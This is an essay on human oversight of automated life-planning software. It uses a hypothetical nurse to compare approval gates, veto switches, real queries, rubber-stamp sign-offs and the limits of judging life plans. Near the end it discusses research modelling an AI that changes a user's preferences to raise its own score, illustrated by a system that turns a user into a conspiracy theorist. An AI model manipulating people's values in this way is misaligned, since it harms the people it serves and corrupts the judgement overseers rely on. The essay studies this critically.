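# Human Oversight of Automated Life-Planning Systems

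## What automated life planning is, and why a human check is proposed

An automated life-planning system is software that recommends, makes or carries out decisions across several areas of one person's life, such as work, relationships, housing, money and care, in pursuit of a long-term plan. A program that weighs a job offer against rent, a pension and a wish for children fits this definition, but a film recommender does not, because it covers only one area and follows no plan. The planned person is the one whose life the system plans, whether or not they chose the system.

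Human oversight is the safeguard people most often propose for such software. An overseer is responsible for checking it. The overseer may be "in the loop", which means no decision takes effect without them, or "on the loop", which means they can stop decisions that would otherwise go ahead. They may also set the rules within which the system works.

An automated life-planning system might propose that a 34-year-old nurse leave her job, move to another city and stop her pension payments for two years. People do all of these things, sometimes in the same month, and some are glad they did. But the steps depend on each other (pausing the pension payments presumably helps pay for the move), so a mistake in one could spoil the whole plan.

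### Advising, deciding, acting

How much the nurse has handed over depends on what the software does with the plan. A system that advises shows her the plan, and she chooses what to do and does it herself. A system that decides chooses for her but leaves people to carry out the plan, so she writes a resignation letter because the plan calls for her to resign. A system that acts sends the letter, signs the lease and cancels the pension payment itself.

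In practice, the line between advising and deciding is blurred. The philosopher Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, describes tools that filter and highlight options, tools that remind and reward, and tools that choose for their users, who keep a veto "if we are lucky". Danaher thinks a navigation app that highlights one route can in effect force the driver's choice, even though the driver is free in principle to take another. A tool that goes ahead by default takes the choice away altogether. If the nurse's system shows her one plan and one large button, it is formally giving advice, but it is hard to say what options she has to choose between.

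It also matters who installed the system. The nurse may have subscribed to it, or her employer, her insurer or a public employment office may have put her on it. If she chose it, she can in principle delete it, which is a crude kind of check. If an institution imposed it, she needs somebody with the authority to overrule it. Danaher gives a case that falls between the two. Insurers offer better terms to customers who accept a device that tracks their driving or their health. Once enough customers accept, insurers may start to count refusal against a person when setting the premium, and the offer becomes close to a threat. Even a freely chosen tool does not belong wholly to its user, since the company that built it goes on monitoring and updating it.

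### The proposal of 2009

Critics of recommender systems like to warn of software that runs a person's whole life. Two short papers from 2009 had already recommended it.

Rodriguez and Pepe (2009), in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1*, argue that artificial intelligence research has spent too much effort on imitating people and too little on amplifying their abilities. Search engines amplify memory, and recommendation engines amplify choice, because no one can read every book or meet everyone in a large city. In what they call the extreme case, given enough data and a rich enough model of the world, it may be possible to design algorithms "more fit to determine the life course" of a person than that person, their family or their community. Their reason is that a human mind can hold only so much of the world and simulate only so many futures. They say computation already beats the human method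 in matchmaking, where services have success rates that trial and error in bars and among friends cannot match. Their only evidence for this is one reference to a book about love on the internet, which is weak support for so broad a claim about planning lives.

The second paper, *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (Rodriguez and Watkins, 2009), provides the design for what it calls a "eudaemonic system". The name comes from eudaemonia, the Greek idea of a flourishing life, which Rodriguez and Watkins treat as a moral responsibility as well as a pleasure. They present such a system as the next stage of ordinary recommender systems.

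A recommender holds a network of people, things and the relations between them. If two customers' purchases correlate strongly, it offers each of them what only the other has bought. It can also use the properties of the things themselves, and offer a second film by the same director. But each service has only its own data, so a system that holds only film data can't suggest a novel for the beach. Rodriguez and Watkins expected the Web of Data to remove this limit. This was a project to publish databases in a common format and link them, so that any programmer could write algorithms that used all of them. By their count it held 89 data sets and about 4.5 billion links, though some twenty of the data sets concerned biology, including catalogues of genes and proteins, and would be little help in choosing a partner. They acknowledged that success also depended on data about the individual. They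 thought a record of how someone's well-being rises and falls with the places, people and activities in their life would allow a machine to work out that person's best future states. A "society of algorithms" would then choose the person's vocation, partner, home, books and restaurants, where family and friends used to advise.

Their most ambitious version is "pre-conate". Conation is an old word for wanting and striving, and Rodriguez and Watkins draw on Thomas Hobbes's idea that our wants get in the way of our contentment. A pre-conate system therefore looks for signs of coming discontent and arranges a remedy before the person feels the need for one. In the nurse's case, it might detect from her shifts and her sleep that she will be exhausted by next winter, and propose the move in spring, while she still likes her job. She would see no reason for the plan. Rodriguez and Watkins accept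 that people would pick options that seem unnecessary to them and "take on faith that the algorithm knows what is best". Rodriguez and Pepe reach the same conclusion, comparing this faith to the trust that people place in their own memories. Their paper nonetheless opens with a line from Ayn Rand that calls faith a short-circuit destroying the mind.

Neither paper names an overseer. Rodriguez and Pepe assume that the model receives feedback, which may include the views of the individual, the family and the community, but this feedback is only an input. If the nurse tells the system that she wants to stay, it may weigh that as one more fact about her and return the same plan. Formally she could still decline, since Rodriguez and Watkins write of her as the one who chooses, but they leave her no ground for declining. A pre-conate system predicts that she will not feel the need, so her sense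 that nothing is wrong no longer counts against the plan. And the friends and relatives who might have told her not to be silly no longer serve as her advisers.

These papers report no prototype or trial, and they do not specify how an algorithm would recognise a best life. They are valuable because they openly state an ambition that products with more modest descriptions can gradually move towards.

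### Outsourcing to an algorithm

*Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* describes the same development in calmer terms. Danaher calls it algorithmic outsourcing, which he defines as offloading a cognitive task to a smart algorithm. People have always outsourced such tasks to each other, as Danaher does when he leaves his tax return to an accountant. He doesn't oppose outsourcing them to algorithms either. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests a budget. He no longer keeps track in his head, and he saves more money than he used to.

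Danaher proposes refusing automated help when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill would spread widely through one's life, and the practical benefit is slight. This rule easily permits automated household budgeting, but life planning is a harder case. Working out what to do with one's life may well be worth doing for its own sake, and someone who stopped doing it would notice the loss well beyond their finances. Yet the benefit might be large, for instance for a person too tired or too poor to think far ahead (Danaher cites research on how scarcity of money or time reduces people's capacity to think). So the rule does not forbid the nurse's system, but it leaves her with the kind of trade-off that leads people to ask for a check instead of a ban.

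Another of his ideas explains why it is hard to decide where the human check should go. "Micro-domination", a term he takes from Tom O'Shea's work on disability, refers to decisions imposed on a person that are each too minor to contest in court but together shape a life. A planning system would make hundreds of these decisions, including which vacancies the nurse sees, which friends it reminds her to call and which flats it never shows her. If an overseer examined only the resignation, the move and the pension, the system would already have done most of its steering through these smaller decisions.

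### How near practice has come

Rodriguez and Watkins expected their system to develop from public databases. Instead, people adopted the chat assistant, and they describe their lives to it in their own words.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often people ask one such assistant what they should do in their own lives. Researchers at the company, which makes Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find requests for this kind of guidance. About 38,000 conversations qualified, or roughly 6%. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The company's examples of typical questions include whether to take a job and whether to move far away, so the nurse's dilemma is an ordinary one. In 22% of cases, people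 mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

Personal guidance is a small part of what assistants do. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Asking for such guidance could still be a common habit. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 study participants said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did, though the sample is too small to represent the public.

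What people ask for matters more here than how often they ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests for options, where the assistant serves as a "strategist", from requests that it pick or approve one course, where it is a "decision-maker". They collected about 140,000 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among the personal questions, decision-maker was the most common of the eight roles in their scheme, though participants asked beforehand had ranked it fourth. Its share rose over the period while the strategist's fell. However, the researchers recruited only people who already used an assistant for personal matters. In an older public collection of chats, they found significant rises in requests for interpretation and judgement but reported no such rise for decisions. The findings suggest a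 shift towards asking assistants to decide, but its size in the wider population is unknown.

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the trial, 2,302 UK residents talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported having followed the advice. For high-stakes advice, the figure was still above 60%. But 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, so much of the reported compliance may reflect what people say after any friendly conversation. The finding closest to life planning is that giving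 the model a participant's personal details raised reported compliance slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. A life-planning system would hold far more such details than the trial supplied. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) documents real conversations in which users accepted an assistant's rulings on their spending, dating and careers as their own standards.

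The evidence so far concerns advice and, at most, decisions. Assistants now also work as agents that fill in forms, send messages and make purchases on a user's behalf. How many people let them carry out life decisions is unknown. Anthropic analysed chat transcripts, which do not show what anyone did next. Cheng and colleagues exclude agentic tasks from their scheme. OpenAI's usage category "doing" includes any request for an output, so drafting the nurse's resignation letter would count as much as sending it, and the data leave out Codex, the company's coding agent. These sources support only the claim that many people bring life decisions to an assistant and many say they act on the answer.

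### What people hope a check will do

Raymond Perrault, who directed the AI Center at the research institute SRI International from 1988 to 2017, makes the usual case for a human check in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a collection of expert views. He argues that human control matters more when a system is likelier to be wrong and when the consequences of an error are worse. He did not foresee full automation of major personal decisions, such as those about employment and residence, and could not imagine an AI system ever deciding which house someone should buy. In the same collection, the futurist Jamais Cascio argues that when software narrows people's options, the damage to human agency can stay minor as long as they can override the software and do something it did not offer.

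Both men assume that human control improves the outcome. Another contributor, Marcus Foth, thought it would be "absolutely a good thing" if the people now in control of decisions were no longer in control by 2035, given what they have done with that control. He was writing about the problems of humanity and the planet more than individual life plans, but the same worry applies to both. If people plan their lives badly, a human overseer may reintroduce mistakes that the system had removed. The case for a human check therefore depends on what people want from it, and they want at least three different things.

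The obvious reason for a human check is to reduce errors. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports research by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who found that following an AI's financial advice would move people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend. They also found that AI struggles to adjust spending after a shock to income. The nurse's plan is likely to cause such a shock, because she leaves one job before the next is certain, and it also leaves a two-year gap in her pension. Advice that is good on average could therefore be poor for her.

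Another hope is that a human check will show respect for the person. In *Should You Outsource Important Life Decisions to Algorithms?*, Boyd (2022) responds to the writer Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who had argued that big data can tell people whom to marry and where to live. Boyd objects that better data would not solve the basic problem. An algorithm built on aggregate happiness figures does not care what the nurse finds important, as a friend would, and a partner would hope to have been chosen for reasons unrelated to a calculation. On this view, the plan could be correct in every detail and still wrong the nurse if she never judged it for herself. Many will find that too strong for pension contributions, but it is harder to dismiss for the choice of a city or a husband.

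People also want someone to be responsible for the result. Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, warns in the Pew collection that AI systems "will always work for someone", and that this someone will not be the user. Danaher uses his robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate the problem of responsibility. A man whose robot cleans the floor can take credit for buying the robot, but for little else. If the system acts on its own and the move goes badly, the nurse's only part in the decision was signing up, and the company can point to that when asked who is responsible.

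The overseer could be the nurse herself, an appointed reviewer or an institution. The nurse knows better than anyone else what she wants, but she may understand pensions no better than the software does. A reviewer, such as a financial adviser or a careers counsellor, could find the gap in her pension but might have no idea whether she would be lonely in the new city. An institution, such as a regulator or the pension fund, would know almost nothing about her, but it could compare thousands of plans and notice that the system sends too many nurses to the same place, which neither she nor her adviser could see.

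No candidate for performing the human check obviously delivers everything people hope for. A reviewer who blocks the plan over the nurse's protest may prevent an error but deny her the respect that the check was meant to secure. If the nurse approves the plan herself, with one tap at the end of a night shift, her approval settles who is responsible for it, even if she didn't understand it.

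## Where the human stands: approving, watching or setting the rules

People often say there is a human in the loop both when a system needs someone's approval to act and when it acts unless they object. Suppose the system plans to send the nurse's resignation letter on Friday, but she works nights all week and never opens the message. If the system needs her approval, it doesn't send the letter, but if it acts unless she objects, the letter goes out and she is left without a job.

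Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clear up this confusion. They note that computer scientists use the phrase both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose defining the terms by what a person's contribution causes rather than by metaphors about where the person stands.

### The gate and the switch

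Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process can never produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they could step in to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate, because the process cannot get past them until they act, and the person on the loop a switch, because they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

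A system can consult someone without putting her in the loop. If it asks the nurse how she feels about moving, but would have produced and carried out a plan even if she had skipped the question, she is not in the loop. The 2009 proposals for eudaemonic systems described this kind of feedback.

An adviser who must sign off on every plan is a gate, necessary for every decision even if they approve them all. If plans can go ahead without sign-off, an adviser who watches them is a switch, necessary only for the decisions they change. When this adviser stays silent, the plan is the same as it would have been without them, though it still matters that they would have stopped a bad one. If they step in and cut the pension pause from two years to six months, that version of the plan exists only because of them.

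An older and finer scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Its ten levels of automation became the standard way to rank how much a computer does by itself. In the wording engineers have used since 2000, the computer suggests one alternative at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 it acts first, and it tells the human less about what it did as the levels rise.

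The move from level 5 to level 6 is one of nine steps on this scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change of kind, because it turns a gate into a switch. If the human does nothing, the system drops the plan at level 5 and carries it out at level 6. Suppose the plan is for a nurse to quit her job, and she falls ill for a week before responding. She keeps the job at level 5 and loses it at level 6. Level 5 isn't always safer, though. If the plan is to accept a good job offer before it expires on Wednesday, she misses the offer at level 5 and gets it at level 6.

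*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also criticises the scale, calling it "mind-limiting" because its single dimension makes more automation always seem to mean less human control. The paper treats the two as separate and recommends high levels of both. It also describes a refinement that divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The nurse's system might search for vacancies and work out her finances on its own but leave the choice and the resignation letter to her, a division that no single number describes well. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, question whether such models describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level usefully records who has the authority to act, but an operator may still exercise that authority very little.

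### In time, afterwards or beforehand

Baum and Laux also divide the work of the person on the loop by when it happens. In synchronous oversight, someone watches the system as it runs and can step in before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, someone reviews what the system has already done and corrects how it will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits before the system acts, such as never pausing a pension, and revises them based on experience.

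"Synchronous" is a slightly misleading word, because oversight counts as synchronous whenever the review happens before a plan takes effect, however much time passes. A careers adviser who reviews the week's plans every Friday, before any of them takes effect, is doing synchronous oversight, but it would be asynchronous if the adviser read them on Monday, after the system had carried them out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read the logs of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. This feedback could improve the AI's later answers, but it comes after the students have received the earlier ones.

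Review after the fact may be good enough for homework, since the system can replace a poor explanation of photosynthesis in March with a better one in April. But by the time a review finds that the nurse should never have resigned, her hospital may already have hired someone else. The review can improve later plans for her and other nurses without repairing this one. A rule set in advance can prevent a bad plan, but only if someone foresaw that kind of mistake, and nobody then examines the plan she actually gets. Only synchronous oversight lets a person examine her particular plan in time to protect her from it.

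It also has to leave enough time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver of the impact only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver was looking down and had almost no chance to use the brake or steering wheel, though both worked. Two days is much longer, but a nurse can easily spend that time working and sleeping.

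Approving every action can be impractical when an agent acts often. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would lose most of the benefit of having the agent if she approved each message, but checking overall patterns from time to time would miss too much to protect what she cares about. A life-planning system that made hundreds of small choices would put the nurse in the same position.

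### What a real question is

Being able to stop a plan is different from being able to affect its contents. Chiodo and colleagues describe the second ability using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. It is an imaginary computer that can pause mid-calculation, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with whatever answer it gets. In their account, the human is the oracle. They don't assume that the human is wise, or even consistent. The human may be tired, may change their mind, or may flip a coin each morning to choose their moral principles for the day. The developer has to design the machine without knowing what the answers will be.

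Chiodo and colleagues define a "real query" to exclude questions that make no difference to the result. A question to the human is a real query if the calculation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. If the system asks the nurse whether she is optimistic about the future and then considers exactly the same plans either way, it has not made a real query. Nor is it a real query if the person can only halt the machine and leave it with no output, as with an emergency stop.

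Whether a question is real can depend on the other questions. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a machine that tries to guess a whole number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers, *m* and *k*. The machine first asks whether *m* is even. The answer alone rules nothing out, because *k* could still make *n* any number. It then asks whether *k* is even, and the two answers together show whether *n* is odd or even. The question about *k* is real only because the machine had already asked about *m*. An inspector therefore couldn't pick out the real questions from a list without knowing how the whole calculation uses them.

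Using this definition, Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In trivial monitoring (a total function), the machine makes no real queries, and the human can only let it finish or stop it. In endpoint action (a many-one reduction), the machine makes exactly one query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. In involved interaction (a Turing reduction), the machine makes more than one query, possibly so many that nobody could set a limit in advance.

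Their example is a route planner. It can show the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or the driver can start by typing that they want to visit their sibling, and the planner can ask when they are travelling, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming with them. It might then suggest taking the train, or travelling on a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

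### Four arrangements for the nurse

The nurse's system could work in the same ways. It could show her a single plan, in which she resigns, moves and pauses her pension payments, and wait for her to accept or refuse it. It could offer her three plans: the original, the same move with her pension payments intact, and shorter hours in her present job. It could also begin with a conversation. If she says she is exhausted, it could ask whether the trouble is the hospital or the night shifts. If she says the night shifts, it would search for a day post in the city where she already lives. Finally, it could give her a finished plan that takes effect unless she vetoes it within 48 hours.

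| Arrangement | If she does not respond | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan to accept or refuse | Nothing happens | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| Three plans to choose from | Nothing happens | In the loop | Endpoint action |
| A dialogue that shapes the plan | The plan stays unfinished | In the loop | Involved interaction |
| One plan with a 48-hour veto | The plan takes effect | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |

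The two classifications disagree about the case where the nurse approves a single plan. Baum and Laux classify her as in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval. Chiodo and colleagues group her approval with the 48-hour veto, because in both cases she can only stop a plan the machine has already finished. I don't think either side is wrong, because they use different criteria.

Baum and Laux consider whether the plan can go ahead without the human, while Chiodo and colleagues consider whether the human has any part in its content.

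A veto with an edit button may give the nurse more say over the plan than a required approval without one. Suppose she can shorten the pension pause during the 48 hours. She is still on the loop, since the plan goes ahead if she doesn't respond. But Chiodo and colleagues count uninvited interventions the same way as answers to questions, so her edit would presumably amount to a real query.

Chiodo and colleagues also ignore the emergency stop, which makes more sense for a route planner than for a life planner. A driver who rejects the only route is left without one, but a nurse who rejects the only life plan still has a job, a home and a pension, and staying put may have been the best plan available. They do accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role.

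They still prefer involved interaction. More real queries give the human's values more chances to affect the result, and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. If the system asks whether the nurse could manage on a smaller pension, she learns that a cut is under consideration and can object before a plan exists.

But a long exchange makes responsibility harder to trace. If a plan fails after a single approval, everyone can see what the nurse approved. If she gave sixty answers, each of which affected the next question, even a complete log may not show which answer led to the gap in her pension. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. The system could ask her to sign the finished plan as well, but her signature would show only that she accepted the gap, not what caused it. A long exchange can also tire her, or consist of many small questions that barely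 change the result.

### Twenty questions

A dialogue also lets a person choose among far more plans than they could read in a list. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible sets of answers, so 20 questions allow 1,048,576 sets. If each set led to a different plan, the nurse could select one in a few minutes by answering the questions. Reading all the plans in a list, at ten seconds each, would take her about four months without breaks.

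In theory the difference is small. Chiodo and colleagues note that a machine that asks a fixed series of questions is equivalent to one that asks a single enormous question at the end. They conclude that people's limits make the series more practical, since human beings "do not operate like abstract oracles". An intake form with 20 boxes likewise lacks the full power of a dialogue, because its questions are the same whatever the nurse says. In a conversation, her remark about night shifts could prompt a question that nobody had thought to put on the form.

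It is also hard to tell from outside whether a person's answers affect the plan. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a developer could make the system ask pointless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, or ignore the answers to serious ones. The nurse could get some evidence by changing an answer and running the system again to see whether the plan changes, but few people will do this.

### A signature that nobody ever refuses

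Suppose an employment office has enrolled the nurse in the system, and an official must sign every plan before it takes effect. If he has not refused a single plan in three years, is he in the loop?

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, "however routine", because no plan would take effect without it. But they would not call someone an overseer just for giving it. An overseer, in their sense, must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. They also hold that oversight is always a role on the loop, even when the same person is a gate as well. Their reason is that someone who has to act for the process to run is a working part of it and may lose the distance needed to criticise it, even though a required signature looks like the stricter check.

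Chiodo and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind. SCHUFA, a German company, supplied credit scores to banks, which were supposed to use them in making their own lending decisions. That would have been endpoint action, but the banks relied on the scores so heavily that, in the view of Chiodo and colleagues, they slipped back into trivial monitoring. If a simple rule such as "always sign" predicts everything the human will do, the human adds nothing to the calculation.

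The official's record doesn't prove that he is useless, though. A careful official would also have signed every plan if they had all been good. His usefulness depends on what he would have done with a bad plan, which we can't tell from three years of signatures.

### The options left out

The other hard case is a nurse who approves everything she sees. The system goes through 400 vacancies and shows her three. She picks one, then approves a flat, a moving date and the pension pause. Each of these steps needs her approval. But she had no part in dropping the other 397 vacancies, which may have included a day post at her own hospital, and she can't veto an omission she doesn't know about.

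The system gives her a real choice among the three jobs if they can lead to different outcomes. But if all three are in other cities, she is only choosing where to move, not whether to move. The order of the steps matters too. By the time the system asks about the pension, she has already resigned and signed a lease, so refusing is much harder than it would have been at the start. She has agreed to every step without judging the plan as a whole.

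Baum and Laux also distinguish two ways a person can form a judgement with a system's help. In complementary intelligence, the person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system. In hybrid intelligence, the judgement depends on the system's way of representing the world. Their example is an intensive care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its models have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can override its alerts, but she does so with ideas she partly learned from it. If the nurse knows the new city only from the system's summary of rents and hospitals, her approval is a weaker check than it would be after a weekend there.

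### Where the decision begins

Whether someone is in the loop depends on where we say the decision process begins and ends. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car makes only with the driver's confirmation, and on the loop for the route, which the car chooses unless the driver overrides it. Nobody can step in when the car brakes by itself in an emergency, but a driver who can adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory control over it.

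Researchers differ on whether entering a destination puts a driver in the loop. Baum and Laux treat the driver as in the loop for the destination, since the car cannot set one without them. Chiodo and colleagues treat the origin and destination that a driver enters into the simplest route planner they describe as inputs that come before the calculation starts, and they class the driver as a trivial monitor.

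Whether the nurse is in the loop also depends on where the process is said to begin and end. If the search for vacancies is a process of its own, it runs without her. If the search, the shortlist and the resignation letter form one process, she is in the loop, because no letter goes out until she approves it. If the process begins when she subscribes, she is in the loop even under the 48-hour veto, because nothing would have happened if she hadn't signed up. A company could use that last description to advertise a human in the loop even though the plan can take effect without her approval.

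The definitions allow this because they leave open what counts as one process. The remedy is to name the decision each time. The nurse might be in the loop for sending the letter and on the loop for pausing the pension, but have no role in choosing which vacancies to show.

### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor. The term originally described an actual control loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which people intermittently program a computer that "closes an autonomous control loop" around a physical process. In an underwater vehicle, for example, information comes up from the sensors, instructions go back down to the mechanical arm, and the sensors register what the arm has done.

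Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems have no such return path. Information arrives from many places and a decision comes out, but nobody routinely expects anything to flow back to each source. They accept that there is a real loop when people give a machine feedback, but point out that its purpose is learning, not oversight. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop just means keeping them informed, so a company could say that the nurse is in the loop and mean that she gets an email. Wilson and colleagues call such flattering language "humanwashing".

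Their objection is less convincing for life planning than for a single loan decision. A planning system that works over many years would act, observe what happened to the nurse's sleep and savings, and plan again, which is a loop in the engineers' sense. But her life would be the thing under control, like the underwater vehicle, and the loop would give her no power over the plan.

Baum and Laux don't need the metaphor either, and say it "obscures more than it reveals". Their definitions depend on whether a decision would take effect if the person did nothing, and whether the person could stop or change it. Wilson and colleagues also want to know who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. The causal definitions help with the timing and the possible effect, but not with what the person can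 see. If the nurse's screen shows her the new salary but not the gap in her pension, she could have a month to veto the plan and still not know why she should.

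## What counts as a mistake in a life plan, and who may say so

Suppose the nurse's screen hides nothing. It shows her the new salary, the gap in her pension and all 400 vacancies, and she has a month to decide and a careers adviser to help her. She might still be unable to tell whether the plan is a good one. A sceptic about human oversight would say that her adviser is no better placed, because a life plan gives an overseer nothing to check it against. The argument has four premises:

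1. A check corrects mistakes only if the overseer can recognise them.
2. To recognise a mistake, the overseer needs a standard that does not depend on the system.
3. For a life plan, the final standard is the planned person's own values.
4. The system helps to shape those values.

The sceptic concludes that the overseer has no independent standard, so the check cannot correct anything. This follows only if the system has influenced every standard an overseer might use. But a system could help to shape the nurse's values by changing her taste in flats, without affecting her wish to live near her mother.

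Premise 1 is nearly right. An overseer can stop a bad plan by luck, but he will also stop good plans that way. If 10 plans in 100 are bad and he rejects every second plan unread, he will stop about five bad plans and 45 good ones. To do better, he has to be able to tell bad plans from good ones.

### The life nobody observes

A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained, but the nurse is 34 and won't feel the cost of a two-year pension gap until she retires. The adviser who approved it will probably have retired by then too.

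Waiting would solve only part of the problem. If she moves and is content five years later, nobody will know whether she would have been happier staying, because nobody can observe that life. Researchers could randomly assign a thousand willing nurses to move or stay and compare the two groups, but the result would describe nurses on average, and she might be an exception.

The nurse's own verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who had picked one option came to value it more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for someone who can't decide whether to move. People also persist in failing courses of action because of what they have already put into them. The nurse might therefore end up satisfied in either city, and her satisfaction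 would be little evidence of which was better for her.

What counts as a mistake also depends on when someone judges it. Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, points out that moving to a city that makes you unhappy could disrupt your routines and push you into a new hobby. A reviewer would record the move as a mistake after one year, but might record it as the best thing the person ever did after ten.

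These are good reasons not to use outcomes as the standard, but people often recognise mistakes without knowing the outcome. A pharmacist who dispenses ten times the prescribed dose has made a mistake even if the patient recovers. Likewise, a plan that misstates the nurse's pension rules is defective on the day the system produces it. The standard is the text of the pension scheme, which the system did not write. So premise 2 is true, but its requirement is easier to meet than the sceptic suggests.

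### When neither option is better

The nurse can work out from the pension rules what the gap will cost her, but not whether a new life is worth the money. That depends on what she cares about, which is why premise 3 is plausible, but her values may not determine the answer either.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some choices are hard because no option is best, however much the chooser knows. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains her view with a choice between working as a musician and working as an accountant, where only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. Someone might think it over carefully and find neither job better. The jobs don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accounting the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Chang calls two options "on a par"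 when neither is better and they are not equal.

More data will not help, because such a choice has no right answer. On Chang's account, the person has to commit herself. By choosing music, she becomes someone who puts artistic pleasure first, and that commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. Kozlovski concludes that people who hand such choices to an AI system give up part of their power to decide who they are.

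Suppose the nurse is choosing between her present post, near her friends, and a day post in the new city. If the two are on a par, an adviser who tells her she has chosen wrongly is mistaken. So is a system that scores the new post at 87 and the old one at 84, because it reports a ranking that does not exist. An overseer could object to the scores without having a view about where she should live.

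Not every philosopher accepts parity. John Broome has argued that in such cases it is vague which option is better. A simpler reply is that the chooser does not yet know enough to rank them. If the nurse only lacks information, more data could help, and the system might know better than she does. But a hard choice and an ill-informed one can feel the same to the person making them, and her adviser may have no way to tell which she faces.

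L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different difficulty. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they value. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and afterwards she may care about things she didn't care about before. Suppose the nurse's plan postpones children until her pension payments resume. She has to judge it by her present values, which a child might change, because she doesn't have her later values yet.

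*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Paul's point to AI assistants. An assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. The paper cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. Somebody still has to set the weights, and the nurse might set them differently at 34 than at 50. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences left the population worse off. Faster updating could partly offset this, but it may make the system swing back and forth. The people were simulated too, so the result is a reason for caution about the design, but it doesn't measure how often the design would harm anyone.

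### A plan that changes its own scorer

All these difficulties would exist without software. Under Premise 4, the system may also have influenced the values by which the nurse judges it. There is some evidence for this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted at least two weeks. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), a chatbot inferred the values of 20 participants, who then compared its chart with one drawn from their own survey answers. Five preferred the chatbot's version. Perhaps it captured something true about them, or perhaps they deferred to the chatbot.

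*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system could come to exert such influence without anyone intending it. In the usual mathematical model, a system chooses actions step by step to get the highest total score, and a fixed "reward function" represents what the person wants. The paper's model, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, lets the reward function change. At each step the person is in a "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the score for an action depends on that state. The system's actions can change the person's state.

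The main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

| What the system does | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored throughout by the original Bob | Scored throughout by the converted Bob |
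|---|---|---|---|
| Shows conspiracy content three times | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |
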